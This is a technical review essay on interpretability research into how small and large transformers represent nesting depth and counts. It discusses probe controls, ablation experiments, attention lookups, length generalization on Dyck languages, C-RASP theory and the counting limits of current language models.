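In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) deleted a single direction, and the share of strings that the model handled without error fell to almost zero. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) deleted the directions for depth and distance, and their models still closed brackets almost as well as before. A year earlier, Tiwari and colleagues had found depth with probes but made no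 claim about its causal role. Both studies start from this kind of evidence.

### Why a good probe score is weak evidence

Tiwari and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. The models read strings of 2 to 50 tokens and predicted which tokens could legally come next. The researchers then trained a separate probe for each counter to pick the right depth from a list, using the 64 numbers that the layer outputs at each token. The probes ranged from linear maps to six-layer networks.

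Even the linear probes were accurate, and they were more accurate on Shuffle-6 than on Dyck-1. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because a counter changes at every token in Dyck-1 but only at about every sixth token in Shuffle-6. The counters in Shuffle-6 also take fewer values, since six bracket types share at most 25 pairs. To check that the method can find a depth code in a model whose algorithm is known, the researchers compiled a transformer from a hand-written program for Dyck-1. The same probes recovered the depth from it.

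Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks for probes that label words. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The example below is for labelling parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model:

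| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it can memorize almost any labels, so its score reveals less about ELMo.

This control doesn't transfer well to brackets, because Dyck-1 has only two bracket tokens and any probe could memorize a random label for each. Tiwari and colleagues randomized the depth labels instead. According to Singh, this gave their linear probes a selectivity of 48.8 points on Dyck-1 and 85.8 points on one of the counters in Shuffle-6. But if the labels are random at every token, memorizing them doesn't help a probe on new strings, so even a very powerful probe will fail the control. A selectivity of 85.8 points also means that the control probe scored at most 14.2%, which is probably less than it would have scored by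 always guessing the most common depth.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) used a stricter control for Dyck-2 that swapped whole sequences of depth labels between strings, so the control probe could still learn which depths are common at each position. That probe reached only 24%, while the real probe reached 100%, so the vectors did contain depth. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell when the probe read a randomly initialized model. A control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, which makes any such control harder to interpret.

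None of these controls tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. It is especially easy for a probe to find depth that the model doesn't use, since Ji and colleagues could read depth from Pythia-1B even before the model was trained.

Training doesn't necessarily remove information that a task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe could still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy was only about 61% when the same type of network started from random ones. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar,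 Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed several linguistic properties from the language model BERT and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt the model's predictions.

A probe for the type of the top bracket is less likely than a depth probe to succeed on a model that was not trained for that task. Jiang trained four-layer transformers on the same Dyck-2 strings to output either the depth or the type of the bracket on top of the stack, then probed all of them for the type. The test strings were matched so that neither the bracket counts nor the last four tokens revealed the type. In the third layer, probe accuracy was 96% in models trained on type and 54% in models trained on depth, where chance is 50%. In these small models, a successful probe for the top type is better evidence of learning than a successful probe for depth. The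 difference disappeared in pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters.

### Removing depth just before the output

Singh used the same one-layer design for Shuffle-2, 4, 6 and 8, and each model made no errors on the validation strings. A linear probe again predicted the depth of one counter. Its weights form a matrix with one row per possible depth, and Singh took the direction to which this matrix responds most strongly (its top singular vector). Call this direction w, with length 1, and let h be the model's final vector at some token. The intervention replaces h with

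h′ = h − α(w · h)w.

With α = 0 the vector doesn't change, and with α = 1 it loses its entire component along w. The edited vector goes straight to the output layer.

As α rose, the model made more errors at individual tokens, and the share of entirely correct strings fell to almost zero. Deleting random directions had no effect. The drop in entirely correct strings overstates the damage at a typical token. If 90% of tokens were correct and errors were independent, only about 4% of 30-token strings would be entirely correct.

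In Shuffle-k, a closing bracket is legal if its counter is above zero. The output layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for that token, r, and adding a constant. The final vector must therefore separate "zero" from "above zero" along each closing bracket's r. A good depth probe is likely to use the same direction, since it also has to distinguish a depth of zero from all other depths.

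Deleting w, the direction found by the depth probe, changes a token's score by exactly α(w · h)(w · r), which would be zero if w and r were perpendicular. The collapse thus shows that w overlaps with the directions from which the model reads its answer. This is evidence that the model uses w, but it covers only the last step. It doesn't show how the model arrived at the count, or whether any part of the model distinguishes a depth of 3 from a depth of 4.

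Deleting a random direction is also a weak control. In 64 dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and r averages 1/64, so the deletion usually changes the score very little.

### A model that has to name the bracket

Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10) and on harder variants with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of up to 18. Their main measure was long-distance accuracy, which is accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The base models scored at least 98.2%, and the harder variants scored above 99.8%.

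They fitted linear probes to the final layer's output, one for depth and one for distance, which is the number of links between two tokens in the tree that the brackets form. In the base model, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. In the harder variants, the depth probe's R² was between 0.71 and 0.89, but deleting the depth direction from those models didn't reduce long-distance accuracy. Deleting eight distance directions from the base model lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

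Attention mattered far more. In the base models of width 64, the second layer's head put about 98% or more of its weight on the bracket at the top of the stack. Equal attention to all tokens would have given that bracket about 1.3%. When Sharma and colleagues masked this link in the harder variants, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they masked a random link.

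A lookup explains the two masking results together better than a sum in which matched brackets cancel. Masking links to closed brackets should also make a summing model fail, and in long strings a random link usually leads to a closed bracket.

Sharma and colleagues also used activation patching to find the stage at which the bracket type reaches the closing position. They changed the type of an opening bracket, which made the model predict the wrong partner, and then restored the original activations at the closing position, one stage at a time. Restoring them at any stage before the second layer's attention didn't help, but restoring them after it repaired the prediction every time. The architecture guarantees this complete repair, since no later component reads other tokens. The failures at earlier stages are more informative because they show that the model gets the type from the second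 layer's lookup, not from information already stored at the closing position.

In one additional training run, the model learned to do the lookup in the first layer instead and was about as accurate. This fits the variety of attention patterns that Wen and colleagues found, although here only the location of the mechanism seems to have changed.

### When random directions do more damage

A successful removal experiment normally shows that the probed directions matter more than random ones. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite for distance in the base model:

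| Directions deleted, out of 64 | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

A random eight-dimensional subspace contains, on average, an eighth of the squared length of any given vector. Removing it therefore damages a little of everything the output layer uses, including the code that separates 20 bracket types. Removing the eight distance directions can be nearly harmless only if they mostly avoid that code. The result is stronger than a plain null result because it shows that the output layer can do without these directions in a model that is easily damaged by removing others.

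Part of the gap may arise because deleting a control subspace removes more variance than deleting a probed one. The two have the same number of dimensions, but the vectors may vary much more along the control subspace. Depth seems to be encoded in directions along which the final vectors vary little, since a probe restricted to the ten directions of greatest variance had an R² of only 0.08. For single directions, Jiang avoids this problem by also comparing the probe's direction with random ones that have about the same variance.

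The results also depend on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three ways of removing linguistic properties from a model. With iterative nullspace projection, which deletes the directions of one probe after another, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones in two of three cases. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise.

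Even with a perfect control, the table would only show how the deletion affects later computation. Sharma and colleagues fitted the probes to the final layer's output and seem to have deleted the directions there too, after the lookup. In a separate test, they removed the same kind of directions from the queries and keys that determine where the second layer attends. Removing 8 dimensions lowered attention to the top of the stack by 78 percentage points, and removing 32 lowered it by 89. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also had a large effect.

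So the model seems to use this information as part of the address for its lookup. Keeping only these directions also harmed the lookup, which means the address contains something else as well. The evidence is limited because Sharma and colleagues report no comparison with random subspaces for this test. Some of the lost attention may be unrelated to distance or depth, because random deletions did a lot of damage to the output.

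### Deleting one direction doesn't delete the depth

A reader of either removal experiment might assume that removing the probe's direction also removes the model's information about depth. Jiang tested this assumption on tasks where the model certainly needed the variable, because the variable was its output.

One of these models was a four-layer transformer trained to output the depth of Dyck-2 strings. In its first layer, all four heads spread their attention almost evenly over the string so far, with slightly more on recent tokens, and the feed-forward network then extracted the depth. This is close to the averaging construction of the first view. Removing the depth probe's direction from the vectors after this layer reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. But a new probe that Jiang fitted to the edited vectors still recovered the depth perfectly.

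Jiang gives an example in which deleting the entry that a probe reads doesn't show whether the model needs the value stored there. A vector stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the researcher deletes the first entry, which the probe reads. If the model also reads the first entry, its accuracy collapses, although the value is still in the second. If the model reads the second entry, its accuracy doesn't change, although the model depends on the value.

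The second outcome occurred when Jiang trained models to report whether the number of ones in a string so far was odd or even. Deleting one probe direction removed less than 5% of the models' above-chance accuracy. Deleting up to 100 directions, found by repeatedly refitting the probe, removed about 95% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, compared with 0.1% for random subspaces of the same size. On the depth task, deleting 32 of 128 directions this way removed 83% of it, compared with 4% for random ones.

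This weakens a conclusion in each study. Singh interprets the collapse as a sign that the model had no other encoding of depth, but a new probe might still have found one. Sharma and colleagues conclude from their null result that the model encodes depth without using it for prediction. But their depth probe has a single output, so it supplies only one direction, and deleting that direction can leave the rest of the depth code intact. This objection applies less to their result for distance, because they also deleted larger subspaces.

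### Different tasks and different places

Once we take the tasks into account, the two results no longer conflict:

| | One-layer models, Shuffle-k | Two-layer models, Dyck-(20, 10) and variants |
|---|---|---|
| Measured task | Which tokens are legal | Which type of bracket closes |
| The answer depends on | Whether each counter is above zero | The type on top of the stack |
| Depth deleted from | The final vectors | Apparently the final vectors |
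| Effect on the measured task | Almost no string entirely correct | No loss in the harder variants |
| Evidence of use before the output | Not tested | Related directions help to steer attention |

What the output layer needs depends on the task. In Shuffle-k, the answer is whether a counter is above zero, so deleting depth from the final vectors deletes the answer. In the Dyck models, the final vectors already contain the bracket type, so the output layer no longer needs the depth that helped to find it.

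Researchers could test this explanation on the existing Dyck models. The models' training strings can end only at depth zero, and at the maximum depth the next token is always a closing bracket. Depth is therefore useful for predicting the next token at both limits, but long-distance accuracy doesn't measure whether a model uses it there. If the explanation is right, deleting depth from the final vectors should make a model predict the end of the string at the wrong times, or predict opening brackets where none are allowed, while it still predicts the correct type of closing bracket. If these errors didn't appear, researchers would have to look for another copy of the depth or conclude that the model doesn't use it.

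Jiang deleted the relevant probe's direction in models trained for either depth or bracket types, and this severely damaged both groups. Jiang found no sign that models store depth in a single fragile direction and bracket types more robustly.

Ji and colleagues deleted stack directions in Pythia-1B early enough for later layers to process the altered vectors. But those directions also encode bracket types, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

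### The same test on subjects and verbs

Sharma and colleagues repeated part of their study with a simple language task. A transformer of the same design read a sentence built from a template and had to choose a singular or plural verb at the end. Up to three phrases with their own nouns separated the subject from the verb, as in "the author near the cars by the tree". These nouns are called attractors because they can draw the verb into the wrong form. The four models trained on this task were at least 99.2% accurate, however many attractors there were.

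A probe could read the subject's number (singular or plural) with at least 99% accuracy. Another could read how many attractors there were, at least on sentences like those in its training data. Masking the link from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced three of the four models to guessing. The fourth also used its first layer for the lookup, and it failed when the researchers masked the link in both layers.

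The result confirms that a small transformer can depend on one attention link on inputs other than bracket strings. It is weaker support for the claim that models encode hierarchical information they don't use. Sharma and colleagues don't report deleting the directions for the number of attractors. Even if deleting them had no effect, that would be little evidence about depth, because a model can find the subject without counting the nouns after it, while a bracket model can use depth in several ways.

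### An experiment that would settle it

To separate the effect of the task from the effect of where the intervention is made, an experiment should use one model that does both kinds of task. The next-token task for bounded Dyck strings in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* is suitable because depth alone determines whether an opening bracket or the end of the string is legal, while the legal closing bracket also depends on the top of the stack.

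Researchers would then change the depth at the current token from d to d + 1 and let the remaining layers run. Singh proposes edits of this kind as the next step. The edit has to come after the model computes the depth but before the lookup. Researchers could calculate the average vector for each depth and add the average for d + 1 minus the average for d, much as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts. This works whether the depths lie on a line or on a curve. The strings in both averages should have the same number of tokens, because a depth code based on uniform attention shrinks as the string gets longer.

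Take a depth limit of 2 and the string `( [ ]`. The depth is 1, and the legal next tokens are `(`, `[` and `)`. After an edit that raises the depth to 2, the different accounts predict different outputs:

| Opening brackets | Closing bracket | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Become illegal | Changes to `]` | The model uses this depth for the limit and as an address, so it finds the closed `[` |
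| Become illegal | Stays `)` | The model uses this depth for the limit but finds the bracket in another way |
| Stay legal | Changes to `]` | The model uses this depth only as an address |
| Become illegal | Neither is clearly favoured | The model uses this depth to read level 2 of a stored stack, which is empty |
| Stay legal | Stays `)` | The model doesn't use this depth, or the edit missed another copy |

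The last outcome would be ambiguous unless the researchers also fitted a new probe after the edit and confirmed that its output was now 2. They would also need random edits of the same size for comparison. With a depth limit of 8, raising the depth from 3 to 4 should leave the opening brackets legal and affect only the closing bracket, if anything.

They could then make the same edit in the final vectors. If the explanation above is right, the opening brackets should still become illegal, but the closing bracket should stay the same, because the lookup has already happened. A single model would then reproduce both Singh's collapse and Sharma and colleagues' null result.

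Similar edits have worked in a much larger model. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes 31 types of edits to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and predicts the output of each in advance. For example, when the input is −2 + 3 × −4, changing the internal representation of 3 to that of 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. On average, the edits produced the predicted output 90.3% of the time. They covered every token and layer where the analysis found the relevant information, which reduces the risk of leaving an unedited copy.

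*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) provides a precedent for counts in recurrent networks. It matches the internal states of networks trained on counting tasks to the variables of simple programs, and tests the match by intervening on those variables. Some networks fitted a program with one running count. Others fitted a program with two separate counts, but only under a more flexible mapping between network and program. Such flexibility can make one network fit quite different programs.

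Researchers should therefore choose the edit on one set of strings and write down the expected legal tokens for another set before they run the model. Jiang wrote down three predictions in advance about how easily probes would read the variables of new tasks from each layer, and none held for both architectures tested.

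## Does the tracking continue beyond the training range?

A model can use its depth code on every string like those in its training data and still fail on longer or deeper ones. If the depth is limited, a network could learn each possible stack as a separate case without learning what one more bracket does. A true counter applies the same rule at every depth. To tell the two apart, researchers measure length generalization by training a model on short strings and testing it on long ones.

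Early results were mixed. In 2020, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal found that small transformers did well on Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k, even on strings somewhat longer than those in training. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and others compared several kinds of network on 15 tasks and found that transformers mostly failed on inputs longer than those in training, while networks with a built-in stack or tape could handle longer inputs on tasks that required one.

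### Four bracket tasks and three tests

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson) compares seven theories' predictions about which tasks are easy or hard for transformers with experimental results. Four of the theories are based on the star-free languages, AC0, TC0 and C-RASP. Two others are based on how much information tokens must exchange. The last concerns how often changing one input bit changes the answer, and makes no prediction for brackets.

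They ran three kinds of test:

1. They trained a four-layer transformer on strings of one length and tested it on new strings of the same length, for lengths up to 256 bracket pairs.
2. They trained transformers on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested them on up to 256 pairs. They tried three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, which makes 27 configurations, and trained each one five times.
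3. They gave five pretrained language models a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off. These strings had up to 128 pairs.

The model had to give the exact set of legal next tokens at every position, and one error made the whole string wrong. A model passed if it got at least 90% of strings right. A task counted as solved if any single model passed up to the longest length.

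| Task | C-RASP's prediction | Same length | Longer than training | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | easy | solved | failed | failed |
| Dyck-1, no depth limit | easy | failed | solved | failed |
| Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | easy | solved | failed | failed |
| Dyck-2, no depth limit | hard | failed | failed | failed |

The six theories that apply all call the depth-limited tasks easy. Without a limit, only C-RASP separates Dyck-1 from Dyck-2.

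The pretrained models' failure is weak evidence about how well they track nesting, because at 128 pairs a model had to write out 257 lists of legal tokens without a mistake. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks but still failed the Dyck tasks. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the Dyck failure to the answer format. All five models are also well behind the best ones available in December 2026.

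### Why the Dyck-1 results reverse

Transformers failed on long Dyck-1 strings after training on long strings, but one succeeded after training on short strings. This is partly because the two tests used different models. The test with long training strings used a single architecture with rotary positional encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key. The test with short training strings searched 27 configurations, and one run out of 135 passed. That model had no positional encoding and an extra start token. It was right on strings of 256 pairs, so a transformer of ordinary size can do the task, and the failure in the other test must come from the architecture or the training.

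The way Altabaa and colleagues sampled their strings probably matters too. They drew uniformly from all correct strings of a given length. Without a depth limit, most long strings go deep and rarely return to depth zero. A string of 256 pairs does so only about twice on average before its end. Both brackets are legal everywhere else, so the model can learn about depth zero from only about 0.4% of the positions inside the string. For strings of eight pairs the figure is about 9%, which makes short strings much better training material. The models that failed at 128 pairs or more got 20% to 33% of strings right, close to the 25% that a model would get by assuming that the depth returns to zero only at the end.

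The same rarity makes the length test easier to pass. In an average string of 256 pairs with no depth limit, a miscount by one level could change the answer at only about 12 of the 513 positions, those where the depth is 0 or 1. With a depth limit of 4, the model must also distinguish depth 3 from depth 4, and there are about 340 such positions. A model that gets 99.5% of these positions right, with independent errors, would get 94% of the unlimited strings entirely right and pass, but only 18% of the limited ones.

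The dilution described under the first view suggests that the depth limit is also hard to apply to longer strings. If a model learned a fixed cutoff for depth 4 on short strings, that cutoff would be wrong on long ones, although a cutoff at zero would still be correct.

Altabaa and colleagues tested neither explanation, but scoring the close calls separately would be an easy way to do it. Until someone does, the table is poor evidence that transformers extend unlimited counting better than limited counting. It does show that ordinary training can, but rarely does, produce a Dyck-1 counter that works at eight times the training length.

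### A theory of which tasks extend

In 2025, Xinting Huang and others proposed a theory of length generalization based on C-RASP. In *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues use a simple version of this theory for transformers without absolute positional encodings.

In the theory, a learner sees the right answers for all strings up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them, where "simplest" roughly means small and with low-precision weights. If a C-RASP program solves the task, some transformer of fixed size solves it at every length. Only finitely many transformers are at least as simple as that one, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training strings are long enough to include all of these first mistakes, the learner can only pick a transformer that is right at every length.

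A transformer trained on Dyck-1 should work beyond the training range because a five-line C-RASP program solves the task. Dyck-2 without a depth limit has no C-RASP program, so there is no such guarantee for it. Both results in the length test agree with this. The depth-limited tasks also have C-RASP programs, but no trained model solved them beyond the training range.

The imagined learner differs from a real one in ways that could explain the failures. Each model trained on 8,192 strings in total, while there are about 300 trillion Dyck-1 strings with 32 pairs and a depth of at most 4. Gradient descent doesn't search for the simplest transformer. The theory also doesn't establish how long the training strings must be, and 32 pairs may be too short. Still, C-RASP's predictions matched the results of the length test on 13 of 16 tasks. The next best theory, based on star-free languages, matched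 on 10.

How well transformers track beyond their training range depends heavily on positional encoding, and the best choice varies by task. Only models without positional encoding passed the unlimited Dyck-1 test. But rotary encoding did better than none in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which trained models with 275 million parameters to follow 8 to 256 assignments to variables. When each assignment gave a variable a new value, transformers without positional encoding got worse as soon as there were more than 256 assignments, while those with rotary encoding lasted to about ten times that length. Models with recurrent layers stayed accurate at 64,000 assignments, the longest length tested. By comparison, both kinds of transformer had learned to track assignments only over a limited range.

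### The character-count curve beyond 150

Todd and colleagues tested whether the character-count curve in Llama-3.1-8B continues beyond the range in which researchers described it. They laid an ideal helix, with one turn per 155 characters, over the model's vectors and measured how much of the variation it captured. They did the same for the versions of the model that they had trained on lines of up to 150 characters.

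| Model | Fit for counts 20–150 | Fit for counts 20–300 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Trained towards the ideal helix | 0.93 | 0.34 |

The fit collapses because the ideal helix starts a second turn and the model's curve doesn't. This is evidence against the helix as a description, but it doesn't show that the model loses count. Training towards the helix reduced line-breaking errors in 95% of the combinations of line width and number of earlier lines, and half of the widths were above 150. The model therefore improved at widths where its curve doesn't look like the target.

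The researchers also chose the limit of 150. Llama was almost certainly trained on longer lines, so counts above 150 are outside the range used to fit the helix but may still be within the model's training range. Deleting the three helix directions had little effect on line breaking at widths up to 150 but made it worse at larger widths. The model seems to rely more on these directions where the ideal helix no longer fits.

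A code made of short circles is more likely to extend beyond the training range, because large values land on points that training has already covered. The month questions from the second view are a test of this. Todd and colleagues trained only on questions where the month's number plus the offset was at most 24, and tested sums up to 96.

| Training | Sums 2–24 | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
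| None | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| All weights, on correct answers | 100% | 78.5% | 42.2% |
| Small update, on correct answers | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| Small update, towards ideal circles | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

Training towards circles gave the best results far from the training range, but within that range only no training at all did worse. The advantage is less certain than it looks in the table, because the last two rows show the best of many settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, training towards correct answers and training towards circles did about equally well on larger sums (44.7% and 45.9%). But when they compared the two methods at the same settings, circles did better on large sums in 73 of 85 cases.

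### Where current models lose count

Large language models count exactly up to some number and then quite suddenly stop doing so. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact answer more than half the time.

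The median capacity was 50 items, the highest was 627, and Claude Fable 5's was 317. Newer models are only slightly better, with the median rising 1.6-fold across release years while context windows grew about 80-fold. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth as wide as the capacity.

A row of opening brackets poses the same problem, since its depth equals the number of brackets. But a model that only has to choose the next bracket rarely needs the exact depth, so these capacities don't limit the depth of nested code a model can handle.

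How far these models can count depends on the symbol, which would not be true of a counter that worked on abstract items. One frontier model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. As a possible reason, Dai and Fan cite an earlier study by Hosein Hasani and others, which located an internal counter that updates at each item and relies partly on separators. When models differ widely in capacity, though, the model matters more than the symbol. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the items, differences between models explained 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the way of writing explained 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%.

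The wrong answers suggest that part of the count survives beyond the limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors, and when Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, its answers stayed correct to the end of the tested range. A model that had only run out of familiar numbers wouldn't do this. But Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred by mistake in its written reasoning.

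In three of the six open models, Dai and Fan also replaced the activations at the last 8 to 12 items with activations from a row of a different length, without changing the text, and then let the row continue. GPT-OSS-20B carried on from the other row's count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and GPT-OSS-120B in 7 of 18. The models seem to at least partly pass a running count from item to item, since replacing the activations at a few items should have made little difference if they had counted the whole row afresh at the end.

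The models track the count less well beyond the range in which they answer correctly. Dai and Fan fitted a linear probe on rows within that range and applied it to longer ones. In early layers, the probe's estimate still rose with the true count in five models, but at only 30% to 50% of the earlier rate. In the sixth, it hardly rose. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. The probe could not recover the exact count of the longer rows from any layer.

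In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested shorter lists, asking seven open models to count 3 to 15 words in brackets. Even on these, the models often failed, each in its own way. Qwen 2.5 32B was always right on lists of 10 common words but only 5% of the time on lists of 11, where it usually answered 12. Yet when a model was wrong, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. In those cases the model had computed the count but failed to report it, so a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the internal counter has reached its limit.

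A probe has its own training range. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted one on lists of 3 to 10 words, it predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 words and was never correct. But when they left out a single length between 11 and 14 and fitted the probe on all the others, it identified the missing length more than 70% of the time. The model usually answered correctly for 12 and 14, so the flat predictions come from the probe. They are also evidence against a pure magnitude code, in which counts increase along a single direction, because a probe fitted to such a code should predict higher counts for longer lists. If the counts lie on a curve instead, later counts move in directions that the probe didn't need for lists of 3 to 10 words.

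Probes for nesting depth are likely to have the same problem. A probe's failure on deeper strings may not show whether the model still tracks depth there.

### Writing the state into the text

With chain of thought, a transformer can read its own intermediate steps and continue from there. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues prove that this removes the fixed bound on what transformers can compute.

Their proof uses a transformer to simulate a counter machine that can run for any number of steps. The machine has a finite list of instructions, each of which checks whether certain counters are zero, changes the counters by fixed amounts and moves to a new state. At each step, the transformer writes a token naming the instruction it has just carried out. To find a counter's value, it counts how often each instruction appears in the text so far and adds up the changes. If "add one" appears seven times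 and "subtract one" five times, the counter has gone up by 2. This takes one count per instruction, so the program's size stays fixed however long the text becomes.

A counter machine of this kind can even store a stack as a base-3 number, with 1 for a round bracket and 2 for a square bracket. For example, `( [` is 1 × 3 + 2 = 5. A push multiplies the number by three and adds a digit, and a pop divides it by three. The machine can only add fixed amounts, so it needs a second counter and many steps to multiply. A stack 20 deep can be a number of almost 3.5 billion, and the transformer would have to write billions of tokens for one push. This is impractical for a parser, but it shows that C-RASP fails on Dyck-2 only when the program must answer without writing intermediate tokens.

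Jiang and colleagues point out that C-RASP programs can't recognize palindromes, even with written steps, because a count doesn't record where the tokens were. Relative positional encodings remove this limit by letting a program count only the tokens at chosen distances. The program can then turn the input into a number that the counter machine can use. The theory of length generalization also applies to these programs, so in principle a model could learn them from short examples.

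Written steps help when the items are easy to tell apart. Ait Hou and colleagues had three models go through the words one by one before giving the total, and accuracy rose to 97–100%. Identical items are much harder. When Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

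Their explanation is that a written count is useful only if the model can find its place in the row again. "That makes 40" doesn't help if all the items look the same and nothing marks the fortieth. A model can't easily get around this by copying the row with numbers added, since the two models that Dai and Fan tested made copying errors after a few hundred items. A model that counts reliably to 50 could in principle count 200 items as five groups of 40, but it would first have to find where each group ends. One open model recounted in groups in its written reasoning, but it often ran out of tokens, and its capacity was 40% lower than without reasoning.

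Dai and Fan also tested a task in which objects swap places. The objects and moves have names, so a model can write down the current arrangement and match it to a step. Reasoning increased the length models could handle in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6.

Real code should be closer to the object task than to a row of identical letters, because it has function names and line breaks where a model can store information such as "two blocks still open after this line". A run of 400 opening brackets has neither.

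Names don't remove every limit, however. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models. All four did well when assignments replaced a variable's value. But when assignments added to the current value, which makes each variable a small counter that wraps around, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

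### Telling a counter from a fitted range

Passing one test on long inputs isn't enough to show that a model has a true counter, because a model with a limited range will also pass if that range covers the test. Even a true counter must eventually fail, since every real model has finite precision, but it fails at a different point and for a different reason.

| Change to the experiment | A counter limited by precision | A range fitted to training |
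|---|---|---|
| Train on strings twice as long and deep | The failure point hardly moves | The failure point moves out too |
| Insert many matched pairs and keep the depth the same | Little change until precision runs out | Errors appear at untrained lengths |
| Increase the depth and keep the length the same | Little change | Errors appear at untrained depths |
| Use a new pair of symbols, after brief training on shallow strings | The old depth limit carries over | The model must learn the deeper levels again |

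The second and third changes matter because most tests increase length and depth together, which makes two different failures look the same. A model that averages over the whole string may fail because the string is long, while a model that has learned a list of depths may fail because the string is deep.

Researchers can then check the rule inside the model. In a model trained to depth 20, an opening bracket should have the same effect on the depth code at depth 25 as at depth 5. That effect would be the same step if the code lies on a straight line, or the same rotation if it lies on a set of circles, after allowing for any rescaling with length. Researchers could also copy the activations for depth 25 into a shallower string, as Dai and Fan did with counts, and add closing brackets. A true counter should allow the string to end after exactly 25 closing brackets.

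Only one of five runs with the same architecture extended Dyck-1 to 256 pairs. The obvious first step is to compare it with the four that failed, which might show what it learned that they didn't.

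## What tools built on one-dimensional features miss

Researchers mostly study language models with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering (adding a chosen vector to a running model's activations to change its output). In their simplest form, all three tools assume that each concept has a single direction. Whether this assumption causes problems for nesting depends on how a model represents nesting, so the four views lead to different predictions about what each tool will find.

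### One concept, one direction, one strength

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. One is that every feature lies along a line. The other is that an activation is the sum of a small number of features. Together they say that an activation h has the form

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

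Each v is a fixed direction, and each f is a number that is zero unless the concept is present, so a concept can vary only in strength.

A linear probe with one output reads a single direction in the hidden state, and each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature writes along a single direction. Steering adds the same vector to the hidden state, whatever its value.

### Eight counts on a circle

If the counts 0 to 7 lie on a unit circle, 45 degrees apart, with 0 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1), a probe that reads only the horizontal position gives 0.71 for both count 1 and count 7. Tilting the probe 10 degrees toward count 1 gives every count a different value, but from lowest to highest the counts are then ordered 4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 7, 1, 0. A probe with two outputs can read both coordinates, which identify each count exactly.

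Steering in a straight line from one count to another moves the vector off the circle. Halfway from count 0 at (1, 0) to count 2 at (0, 1), the vector is (0.5, 0.5), which points towards count 1 but has a length of only 0.71 instead of 1. Layer normalization doesn't restore the length, because the rest of the residual stream keeps its size and the count makes up a smaller part of the whole. Halfway from count 0 to count 4 at (-1, 0), the vector is zero and represents no count.

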